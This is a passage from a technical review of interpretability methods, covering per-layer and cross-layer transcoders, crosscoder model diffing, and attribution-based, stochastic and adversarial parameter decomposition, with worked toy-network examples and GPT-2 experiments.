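Per-layer transcoders don't need to describe information that the residual stream only carries forward, but they still duplicate latents when several consecutive MLPs strengthen the same concept. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen latents with per-layer transcoders, which cross-layer transcoders replaced with latents at layer 1. In their graphs of a single prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer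 ones.

The shorter path may leave out steps that the network actually computes. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen latents also switch on a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that, if the network works this way, their dictionary misdescribes it.

### How much behaviour does the replacement keep?

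If the latents captured the MLPs' computation completely, one could replace every MLP with the dictionary without changing the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues made this replacement in the 18-layer model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded many easy cases. It is also demanding because an error at one layer alters the input to the next.

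When they study a single prompt, they use a more accurate version. They measure the dictionary's error at each layer and add it back as a fixed correction, and they hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches the original network's exactly. The correction would produce this match for any dictionary, so the match is not evidence that the steps are right.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew much larger over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. In a separate test, the influence of one latent on another in the graphs had a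 rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which experiments to run, but each proposed mechanism still needs its own test.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out part of the computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found that token. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model chose B because of something at option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the answer.

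### The same output by another route

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that replacing a layer is riskier than describing an activation, because different computations can produce the same output, just as different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. An SAE's latents describe what the activation contains, and an awkward choice of latents makes the description hard to use without making it false. A transcoder is a claim about how the layer computes its output from its input. It can have readable latents and a low error on its training text while computing the output differently from the network, and then it may go wrong on other text. It also has many more neurons than the layer it replaces, so it can use methods that the layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues object to transcoders on similar grounds, as their requirement of form implies.

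Olah built a small example with a known mechanism. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, which it computes separately for each number:

yᵢ = σ(xᵢ) + σ(−xᵢ)

When most of the numbers in each input are zero and the rest are random, a transcoder easily finds this solution, with one latent for the positive part of each number and another for the negative part. Olah then made one input, p, appear repeatedly in the training data, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detects p as a whole and outputs the full answer.

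With convenient numbers, such a latent contributes

y = p · σ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

On the input p, this latent has value 1, so it correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places. The network's method takes three active latents to do the same, so the sparsity penalty favors the single latent. Olah found that such latents appear when repetition and the penalty are together strong enough, even though the network doesn't treat p specially.

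If x₁ drops from 1 to 0.9, the network's output changes from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1). But the latent's value drops to 0.9, so it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

This is another case of composition, like the "blue square" latent. In an SAE, the merged latent still reconstructs the activation correctly. Here it also makes the second output falsely appear to be caused by the first input.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare these dependencies directly. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. At p, for the first three places, the two tables are

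| | Network | Latent for p |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of x₁ on y₁, y₂, y₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effect of x₂ on y₁, y₂, y₃ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effect of x₃ on y₁, y₂, y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The outputs agree at p, but the tables differ by 1 in six places, so the sum of squared differences is 6. Olah adds this sum to the loss. Calculating the full table would take far too much compute in a large model, so the method multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average.

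In the toy network, this removed the latent for p and left only a slight tilt in some others. Olah stresses that the work is preliminary and mentions two difficulties. A transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by using latents that have large weights but are barely active, which change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. And in a network with superposition, the true Jacobian includes unwanted side effects of the overlap, so it would be a mistake to match it exactly. Researchers would therefore have to choose how closely to match it, which adds another setting that could affect the latents.

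Olah also notes that a transcoder can depart only so far from the network's own steps, because it has to produce the right result after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained. Suppose that A causes B in one MLP, and B causes C in the next. A faithful dictionary uses two latents, one that reads A and writes B, and another that reads B and writes C. But in a cross-layer transcoder, the latent for A can also write C directly, which makes the second latent unnecessary.

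The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is lower for the shortcut than for the two faithful latents. It applies the function tanh, which rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, to a constant k times the latent's value times the length of all its decoder directions joined into one vector. If every value and every separate direction has size 1, the two faithful latents have a total penalty of 2·tanh(k). The shortcut has one latent whose joined directions have length √2, so its penalty is tanh(1.41k). That is about 30% lower when k is small and half as large when k is large. As in absorption, the penalty is lower because one latent replaces two.

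The shortcut works if A is the only cause of B. If B has other causes, each of their latents can write C too. Even when C depends on a combination of inputs, a wide dictionary can have a separate latent for each combination. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy network that computes a logical function in known steps, where the dictionary replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. It also reports that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models. At least one account must then be wrong, but we can't tell which without knowing the real computation.

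These results matter for the causal test described earlier because Shi and colleagues treat substituting a recovered feature into the network as a lower standard than explaining the network's computation with it. A transcoder with low error has passed only the substitution test.

### Latents that seem to belong to one model

Training one crosscoder on two models is a way to find what changed between them. If a latent's decoder direction has zero length in one model, that model presumably lacks the feature. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups. The great majority were shared by both models, and between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each. Some exclusive latents had striking interpretations, but they could not readily interpret most of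 them. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that exclusive latents tend to fire often and on unrelated things.

The penalty itself can make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose that a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the activation in the first model and a vector of length s in the second. Let the latent's value be 1, and let u and w be the lengths of its decoder directions in the two models. The part of the loss that concerns this latent is

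(1 − u)² + (s − w)² + λ(u + w)

The best choices are u = 1 − λ/2 and w = s − λ/2, or w = 0 if s is smaller than λ/2. At λ = 0.4, a feature with s = 0.2 gets a second direction of length zero. The latent then appears exclusive to the first model, although the second model has the same feature at a fifth of the strength. A researcher can check for this after training by refitting the latent's direction in the second model without a penalty, with the latent's values held fixed. In the example, the fit would recover the missing 0.2.

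False exclusives can also arise because the penalty doesn't favor one shared latent over two exclusive ones. If a feature has length 1 in both models, a shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and two exclusive latents that always fire together add the same total. Only the limited number of latents creates pressure to merge the pair. A larger dictionary relaxes that pressure, so we would expect it to contain more of these false pairs, even though neither model has changed.

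Lindsey and colleagues discuss an alternative penalty based on the length of all the directions joined into one vector, which the cross-layer transcoder also uses. The penalty for a shared latent is then √2, less than for separate latents, so this version favors merging. They suggest it for work that doesn't need to find latents specific to one layer or model. Both penalties affect what counts as one unit.

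### Dictionary size is still a free choice

Transcoders and crosscoders change what a dictionary decomposes, but the researcher still decides how many latents it has. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a latent that fired on all twelve, but each latent fired on only some of them. Latents also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. Bushnaq and colleagues report feature splitting in per-layer and cross-layer transcoders too.

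Some of this splitting could reflect the network. A transcoder's latent covers both a cause and an effect, and several separate causes may lead the model to predict "during". An SAE trained on the output could describe them all with one latent, while an accurate transcoder would need one for each cause. But the number of causes can't depend on dictionary size, so at least part of the splitting comes from the method.

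Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping related latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Smaller dictionaries have more general latents but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the field needs a hierarchical design in which broad and narrow latents coexist. Like Paulo and colleagues, they mention Matryoshka training as a possible solution.

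The Matryoshka loss is simple to apply to a transcoder by having each nested reconstruction approximate MLP(x) instead of x. *Sparse Transformer* includes this version, and the nested transcoder beat the nested SAE on every metric, just as transcoders beat SAEs with the other kinds of sparsity. This result supports predicting MLP(x) rather than reconstructing x, but it doesn't show whether a nested transcoder has better latents than an ordinary one of the same size, or whether nesting would preserve a general latent for "during".

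Nesting would probably also cause hedging. In a transcoder, hedging would blur both a broad latent's meaning and its claimed effect on the next layer.

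## How does parameter decomposition look for mechanisms in the weights?

Parameter decomposition writes a network's own weights as a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. The parts meet the test of form almost automatically, because they add up to the weights. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders instead learn new matrices that imitate something the network produces.

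### Writing the weights as a sum

We can list all of a network's weights in one long vector θ. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for C vectors of the same length such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a parameter component, a vector with an entry for every weight in the network, so one component can involve several neurons or layers. Most of its entries can be zero. In their example, a network has learned that the sky is blue, and they suppose that a single vector holds this fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on text that uses the fact, but even removing the vector completely makes no difference on other text.

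Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights a little at a time, so whatever the network learns to do ends up in them. This is a good reason to look for mechanisms there, but it doesn't show that the weights divide in only one way, because training leaves only a total, with no record of the parts that went into it. Braun and colleagues therefore state a further assumption, that the mechanisms add up to the weights and the network can do without the ones it isn't using. They call this parameter linearity, and they regard whether large networks satisfy it as an empirical question.

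Braun and colleagues argue that a transcoder can always be made more fine-grained by adding latents, because its dictionary doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. In parameter decomposition, the components must sum to the trained weights, so adding one means subtracting its weights from the others. Suppose a layer of a language model only multiplies its input by a d × d matrix. Larger transcoders can describe this layer with ever narrower latents. Braun and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to return a single component, the matrix itself, however many components the researcher allows.

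How a weight matrix splits into parts depends on its inputs. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, returns its input unchanged. If the only inputs are multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), one at a time, we can split the matrix into a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second, and each input needs only one of them. If the inputs are instead multiples of five directions spread around the plane, a part used for only one direction would have to output zero on the other four. But any two of those four combine to give every point in the plane, so the part would output zero on every input. The matrix can't be split by feature because it has more features than dimensions, which is the same superposition that makes activations hard to read.

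### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, trains all the components together. For each batch of inputs it does the following:

1. Add up all the components and measure the mean squared difference from θ. This is the faithfulness loss.
2. Run the original network and estimate how much each component matters to the output on each input. This estimate is the component's attribution.
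3. Keep the components with the largest attributions and set the rest to zero, by the same batch top-k rule that BatchTopK SAEs apply to latents.
4. Run the network with only the sum of the kept components as its weights, and measure how far its output is from the original. This is the minimality loss.
5. Penalize the kept components for complexity. This is the simplicity loss.

The simplicity loss favours components that have low rank and span few layers. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces needed to build it. Rank changes in jumps, so training can't reduce it gradually. APD instead penalizes the sum of |s|ᵖ over the matrix's singular values s, which are the strengths of its separate pieces, with p between 0 and 1. This pushes weak pieces to zero. How finely APD divides the network still depends partly on the weight chosen for this loss.

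For the attribution, APD uses the gradient, the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If fₒ is one of the network's outputs, the estimated effect of removing component c is

sum over all weights i of (∂fₒ/∂θᵢ) · P_c,ᵢ

APD then takes the root mean square of this over the outputs. The alternative, running the network once for every combination of removed components, is impossible in practice.

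However, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose an output equals a weight w, capped at 1, and w is 3. A small change in w doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. APD would therefore treat w as unused, even though removing it would take the output from 1 to 0.

A more basic problem is that components can have the right sum and the right outputs without having anything to do with the network's mechanisms. Braun and colleagues give an example. Train a separate small expert network for each task that the original can do, and let these be the components P₁ to P_C₋₁. Then define the last component as whatever is left over:

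P_C = θ − (P₁ + … + P_C₋₁)

The components add up exactly to θ, and one expert is enough on any input, but the experts may work quite differently from the original network. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that idle components can be removed partly or fully, in any combination, without changing the output. APD uses attributions to approximate this requirement rather than testing it directly, and in some experiments it also trains the hidden activations to match the original network's.

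### Five components from a matrix with two rows

The toy model of superposition, in which Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two numbers, shows what a good answer looks like. It rebuilds its input x as

x̂ = σ(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns. If the columns form the pentagon described earlier and have length 1, W is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
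|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second row | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

When only feature 2 is present, with value t, Wx is t times the second column of W, because every other column is multiplied by zero. The other columns still cause slight interference when the network applies Wᵀ, but b and σ should remove most of it. So the natural components are five matrices, each with one column of W in its original position and zeros elsewhere. Each has rank one, and together they sum to W.

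If each feature is to need only its own component, the matrix in the first multiplication can be decomposed in only one way. The component for feature 2 must map that feature's input to the matrix's second column and the other four inputs to zero, which determines all ten of the component's entries.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't find these components because it returns no more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which is two here. The two rows are a valid SVD, but almost every input, including one with only feature 2, needs both of them. The two singular values are also equal, so any rotation of the pair is an equally good SVD. The five columns avoid both problems because parameter decomposition also considers which inputs occur.

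APD came close to the right answer. Braun and colleagues compared each column of W with the matching column of the best component. In the five-feature version, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the components' columns were about 11% too short. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the columns were 6–7% too short. They think this shrinkage comes from a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses. The five-feature version was also brittle, and they got the result only after changing how they calculated the attributions.

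### Random ablation instead of gradients

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) keeps the goal and changes almost everything else about the method. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Subcomponent c takes the dot product v_c · a with the activation a and outputs u_c scaled by the result. The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the rank of the matrix, so the method can find more pieces than SVD can. Subcomponents that always act together can later form one larger component.

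Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, which says how far training may switch it off. A small neural network predicts g from the number v_c · a. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The mask is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0.4, it keeps at least 40% of its strength, and if g is 0, it can have any strength from nothing to full. The masked network has to give the same output as the original.

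Training minimizes four losses. The first is the faithfulness loss from APD. The next two measure the change in output, one with random masks on every layer at once and the other with masks on one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents. Without it, the method could set every g to 1 and never remove anything.

The random masks deal with the leftover component in the earlier example. Suppose that expert 1 has importance 1 on some input, every other component has importance 0, and the masks of all the others happen to be 0.5. The network's weights are then

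P₁ + 0.5·(θ − P₁) = 0.5·θ + 0.5·P₁

This is the average of two unrelated networks, which usually computes nothing useful, so the output loss is high. APD never runs the network with these weights. Random sampling does test such combinations, but it seldom finds the worst one. Later work deliberately searches for damaging combinations.

SPD also repairs several practical faults:

| Fault of APD | Change in SPD |
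|---|---|
| Every component can be as large as the whole network | For a 50 × 1,000 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000 |
| The researcher must guess how many components are active, and results are very sensitive to the guess | The importance values decide how many are active |
| Gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removal | Training removes parts and measures the effect |
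| The simplicity loss shrinks the components | The penalty applies to g, so it puts no direct pressure on the size of the weights |
| On each input, only the selected components learn | Every subcomponent almost always stays partly on, so it can correct its mistakes |

The researcher still has to guess the weight on the importance penalty, but Bushnaq and colleagues find that its exact value matters much less than that of k.

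### Results on small networks

On both versions of the toy model of superposition, SPD recovered the columns of W with an average similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1%. In the smaller run, five of the 20 available subcomponents matched the columns, and the other 15 had almost no weight. An SAE with 20 latents could have used the other 15 for finer or combined features. This result matches the prediction from the argument about sums, though only in one small network.

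Bushnaq and colleagues then tested that argument by inserting an identity matrix between the two steps of the same model. In the five-feature version, the identity matrix should decompose into two rank-one subcomponents that are active on nearly every input, and W should decompose into five. SPD found exactly these seven, while APD failed on this model.

Another network must compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. It receives 100 numbers, most of them zero, and must return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because there are too few neurons to give each function its own, the trained network spreads each function over several neurons. Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, because some always become inactive during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. When they removed a random half of the components, the error rose little if they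 kept the components for the nonzero inputs, but it rose a lot if they removed those too. However, some components also computed part of a second function.

SPD decomposed half of this network differently from APD. Both methods split W_in, the matrix that feeds the neurons, into 100 parts, one for each input. APD also split W_out, the matrix that leaves the neurons, into about 100 parts, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that all act together, which amounts to one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because k was badly chosen. They had been unsure beforehand which result to expect, so there was no agreed ground truth for checking either method on W_out.

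The disagreement probably arises because the number of parts in W_out depends on how much error the researcher will accept. We can write W_out as a sum of 100 pieces that each produce one output. When only input 7 is active, the seventh piece produces the right answer and the other 99 produce only interference. The network therefore needs one piece if we ignore the interference, but all 100 if the decomposition has to reproduce it. In that case, 50 rank-one pieces can do the same job. SPD moves towards one piece per feature when the importance penalty is too strong, but the errors in its output are then larger.

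The other tests spread the neurons over several layers. With two layers of 25 neurons each, SPD found subcomponents in both layers for each of the 100 functions. It also succeeded with three layers of 17 neurons each and 102 functions, while APD had trouble beyond two layers. The results for these deeper networks varied with the random seed, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect unlucky starting values are the cause.

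### Does the 50-neuron network compute in superposition?

Braun and colleagues chose the 50-neuron network because realistic networks may perform more computations than they have neurons. They suspected the network might not depend on sparse inputs as superposition does, so they called what it does "compressed computation". Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network performs well because of an accident in the design.

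The network first stores each input along its own random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A bypass then carries the inputs past the neurons to the output. Random directions in this space overlap slightly, with a typical inner product of about 0.03, so each input leaks a little into the outputs of the others. The neurons have to cancel this leakage as well as compute the 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues show that their task is equivalent to fitting

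y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the leakage with its sign reversed.

To see whether M matters, we need to know how well 50 neurons can do without sharing. If the network does not compute a function, its average squared error while that input is active is ½ · ⅓ ≈ 0.167, because the error is zero for negative inputs, which occur half the time, and the average of x² between 0 and 1 is a third. If it computes 50 functions perfectly and leaves out the other 50, the average over all 100 is half that, 0.083. The original network's error is lower, which looked like evidence that it was computing more than 50 functions.

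The advantage disappears without M. For sparse inputs, networks trained with M set to zero do no better than 0.083, and a network trained with M immediately loses its advantage when fine-tuned without it. The advantage also grows with the size of M, up to a size that Shi and colleagues put at about 0.03, close to the natural overlap. The neurons mostly read and write within 50 directions determined by M, so the network seems to do well by fitting the leakage. Bhagat and colleagues have not fully explained how the network does this, and their best hand-built version performs worse than the trained one.

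This does not make the decomposition of W_in wrong, but it does make it weak evidence that APD or SPD can separate computations that share neurons. The 100 inputs have 100 independent directions, so the argument about the columns of W applies here too. Any first layer that reads 100 sparse inputs in this way splits into 100 parts, one for each input. We would therefore expect 100 parts whether the network computes 100 functions in superposition or mostly cancels leakage.

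Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) have since built a better test case in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the bypass and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose a network can make either errors of 1 on half the functions and 0 on the rest, or an error of 0.71 on every function. The average squared error is 0.5 in both cases, but the average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Minimizing the fourth power therefore favours a network that handles every function moderately well.

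When trained on squared error, the network learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 that of a network computing only half of them. Each feature activates a group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 groups. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity that one feature produced and placed it on another feature's neurons, the second feature's output was always the strongest. A description with just three numbers and the list of groups had a loss only 13% above the trained network's. The researchers plan to use this network to test APD and SPD.

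### From toy networks to GPT-2

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applies SPD to networks with attention, which required changing how SPD predicts causal importance. The original method predicts it from each token alone, so it could give both instances of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same importance, even though the second matters more for what follows. The new version adds a small attention layer so that the predictor can also use other tokens.

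Their toy transformer has two attention layers. It reads a sequence that contains a special token at a random place and again at the end, and it has to predict the token that followed the first one. To do this, the model must record, at the token after the special one, which token came before it. At the final token, it must then find that earlier token and copy it. In attention, query and key matrices determine which earlier token to look at, and value matrices carry information from it. SPD found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix, one in the first value matrix, and 11 in the second value matrix. Christensen and Smith think the second value matrix needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

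These parts match the expected two-step circuit. When the researchers removed the position information from the query in the first step, attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09, as it should if that step finds the previous position. The decomposed network gave almost the same outputs as the original. Its attention patterns were very close in the second layer but noticeably different in the first. This difference may be harmless, since the first layer's attention matters at only one position, but it shows that close agreement in output doesn't guarantee the same internal steps.

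The GPT-2 Small experiment used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD kept 96 subcomponents active. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only for Bryant, on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only for "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original model made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and hardly affected the other. For Bryant, removing both directions had a larger effect than removing either one. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

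The causal effect is real, because the researchers edited the original weights. It's less clear what the subcomponents do. Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the network stores the fact. But removing a part that helps the model recognize Bryant at all would also make "basketball" less likely. Asking the edited model for other facts about him, such as the city he played for, would distinguish between the two explanations.

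Two sentences are also very little text on which to decompose a model. Christensen and Smith note that when processing the text uses only a small part of the model, training can use the idle subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit. They counter this by decomposing a random selection of layers at each step, so that a new circuit can't rely on its other parts being there. They say most of their evidence for faithfulness comes from ablations, and that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers.

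Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed Local Loss Landscape Decomposition in 2025. For each input, the method measures how far the network's output is from a baseline output and calculates the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It then looks for a set of directions in weight space, a few of which can reconstruct the gradient for any one input. As Christensen and Smith explain, it reconstructs these gradients rather than the weights themselves, and its parts can have a rank above one. The directions show which small changes to the weights matter on which inputs, but not necessarily what would happen if one removed a part entirely, as in the example of the capped weight.

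### What can success on a toy network show?

Toy networks with known parts are useful for ruling out methods. SVD can't find the five columns even in principle, and APD's failure on the network with an identity matrix was a good reason to replace it. Success is harder to interpret because the researchers used their knowledge of the answer. Braun and colleagues often had to adjust the settings extensively before APD found the correct solution, and someone who doesn't know the solution can't tell when to stop adjusting. Bushnaq and colleagues needed less tuning, but they still used the known answer to decide which subcomponents belonged together.

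The known answer can also be wrong. Researchers twice revised their view of the 50-neuron network after an initial decomposition had looked successful, once about how W_out divides and once about whether the computation is spread across the neurons as intended.

A stricter test would give a trained network to people who don't know how it works and ask them to choose the settings and group the parts. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained would suit this test, because they worked out its mechanism without parameter decomposition. Its first matrix would be the easier one, since the column argument already implies 100 parts. The second would be harder because it has a rank of at most 50 but must produce 100 outputs, and APD and SPD gave different results in that situation.

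## Does parameter decomposition avoid feature splitting in a language model?

On the toy model of superposition, SPD left its spare subcomponents with almost no weight. If the same thing happens in a language model, the number of parts will depend on the network and barely at all on how many the researcher allows, which has not been true of any sparse dictionary.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026). The number of subcomponents in use stayed nearly constant, but the evidence that separate runs find the same subcomponents is much weaker. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because APD already referred to an earlier method), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importances. Its two main additions are a search for the most damaging way to remove subcomponents that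 are supposedly unnecessary for a given input, and a penalty on subcomponents that are often necessary.

### Why must unneeded parts be removable in any combination?

SPD's subcomponents add up only approximately to the weight matrix W. VPD puts whatever is missing into an extra part, the delta component:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ)

The parts now add up to W exactly, but only by definition, and this would mean little if the network's output depended on Δ. Because Δ can have any rank, it could contain something complicated. VPD therefore fixes Δ's causal importance at zero on every input, so the network has to give the same output with or without Δ. A further penalty keeps Δ small.

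The same demand applies to every subcomponent that an input doesn't need. The model should do equally well with or without it, according to the *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, which developed VPD with outside researchers.

The any-combination rule is stricter than a test that removes all the unneeded parts at once. Suppose that part A raises the score of some token by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the all-at-once test would class both as unneeded. But removing only A lowers the score by 5, so both parts are causally important under the any-combination rule.

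Bushnaq and colleagues show what goes wrong without the rule by constructing a useless decomposition. For every text x in the training data, they make up a set of weights θₓ with which the network gives its original output on x. They give θₓ an importance of 1 on x and 0 on all other texts. They then add one last component, equal to the trained weights minus all the made-up ones, with an importance of 0 everywhere. The components sum to the trained weights, each text needs only one of them, and they reproduce the network's original output on every training text. But the result is a lookup table that we could build from the network's outputs without looking at its weights, and it wouldn't tell us anything about new text. It is an extreme version of Braun and colleagues' example of separate expert networks, with one expert for each text.

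The table passes any test that removes all the unneeded components together, but fails as soon as we put one back. If we keep θ₁, which handles text 1, and restore θ₂, the network runs on θ₁ + θ₂, the sum of two unrelated sets of weights. There is no reason to expect the right output on either text.

The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose a set of subcomponents S₁ is enough for text 1 and S₂ is enough for text 2. If unneeded parts are harmless, the union of S₁ and S₂ must be enough for both texts. A researcher could then start by explaining single texts, move on to explaining a kind of text, such as code with brackets to close, and in principle explain the whole network. In the lookup table, by contrast, combining two correct entries produces something that explains neither text.

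The rule also matters because of how VPD decides which parts are needed. A separate transformer reads the network's activations at every layer, for the whole text including later tokens, and predicts all the importances. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model it helps to decompose. A selector that large could do some of the computing itself. In the lookup table, the selector does nearly all the computing, because the answer depends on which entry it picks. The rule guards against this, because if the output stays the same when we restore the parts the selector rejected, its choice can't be supplying the answer.

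### Eight pieces for a two-dimensional map

Feature splitting is a milder version of the lookup table, with one narrow part for each kind of input instead of one for each text. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the any-combination rule also prevents feature splitting.

Take a part of a network that copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged, so that W is the identity matrix I. Two rank-one pieces can do this, one for each coordinate, and most inputs need both. Now suppose that the inputs have length 1 and point in eight directions, 22.5° apart over half a circle. We could use eight pieces, one for each direction:

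Pₖ = vₖvₖᵀ

Here vₖ is the unit vector in the k-th direction. If the input x points along v₁, then P₁x = x, so a single piece copies it perfectly. This seems to reduce the number of pieces needed from two to one, which halves the penalty on importance.

But the other pieces respond to x as well. Each Pₖ returns the part of x that lies along vₖ, and this is zero only for the one perpendicular direction. The eight pieces together add up to 4I, so the delta component has to be

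Δ = I − 4I = −3I

On the input x, the seven other pieces add 3x and Δ subtracts 3x. These pieces and Δ all have zero importance, so the rule lets us remove any of them, fully or partly.

| What stays on besides P₁ | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | x |
| All seven other pieces and Δ | x |
| All seven other pieces, without Δ | 4x |
| Only Δ | −2x |
| The three pieces on one side of x, and half of Δ | A vector about 1.6 times as long as x, turned 50° away from it |

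The first two outputs are correct, and an all-or-nothing test would check only those two. The honest decomposition, by contrast, always outputs x, because both of its pieces have an importance of 1 and Δ is zero, which leaves nothing to remove.

Dividing all eight pieces by four makes them add up to I, so Δ disappears. But P₁ then returns only a quarter of x, and copying x takes seven of the eight pieces, which makes the importance penalty much larger than it was with two pieces.

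If N pieces are spread evenly over d dimensions, they add up to N/d times the identity, and removing unneeded parts can move the output anywhere from (2 − N/d)x to (N/d)x. This range is the single point x when N equals d, and it widens with each additional piece. So giving VPD more subcomponents doesn't let it split this map without a penalty.

A transcoder avoids this problem because each of its latents has its own threshold. The input along v₁ has an inner product of 1 with v₁ and about 0.92 with each of the two nearest directions. With a threshold of 0.95, only the latent for v₁ is active, and it can return x exactly. The other seven are silent and don't affect the output, so the transcoder can add a latent for every new direction in the data. VPD can't do this, because a weight matrix has no thresholds and every piece left in it acts on every input.

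### Searching for the most damaging masks

Running a language model with every combination of thousands of partly removed subcomponents is infeasible, so SPD tries random masks, in which a random number r sets each subcomponent's strength between its causal importance and 1. These masks are enough to reveal the split in the eight-piece example. The split decomposition has an average squared error of 1 under random masks, compared with zero for the unsplit one, although its squared error is 9 when the output is 4x or −2x.

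In a larger network, random masks can miss a serious fault because the errors cancel. Suppose 1,000 parts are deemed unneeded, but half of them each raise some score by 1 and the other half each lower it by 1. Random masks typically shift the score by about 9. Keeping all the parts that raise it and removing the others shifts it by 500, but random sampling would practically never produce that combination.

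Bushnaq and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved from toy networks to language models. When they trained on random masks alone, they could later find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also chooses r by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving it in the direction that most increases the error. The error is the KL divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero when they match.

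A full search at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD runs only three search steps each time and carries the resulting masks over to the next batch. The random masks stay in the loss with equal weight, where they keep training from stalling early on and protect accuracy in the average case. In a control run without the search, the prediction loss was much worse, especially when the unneeded parts were almost completely removed.

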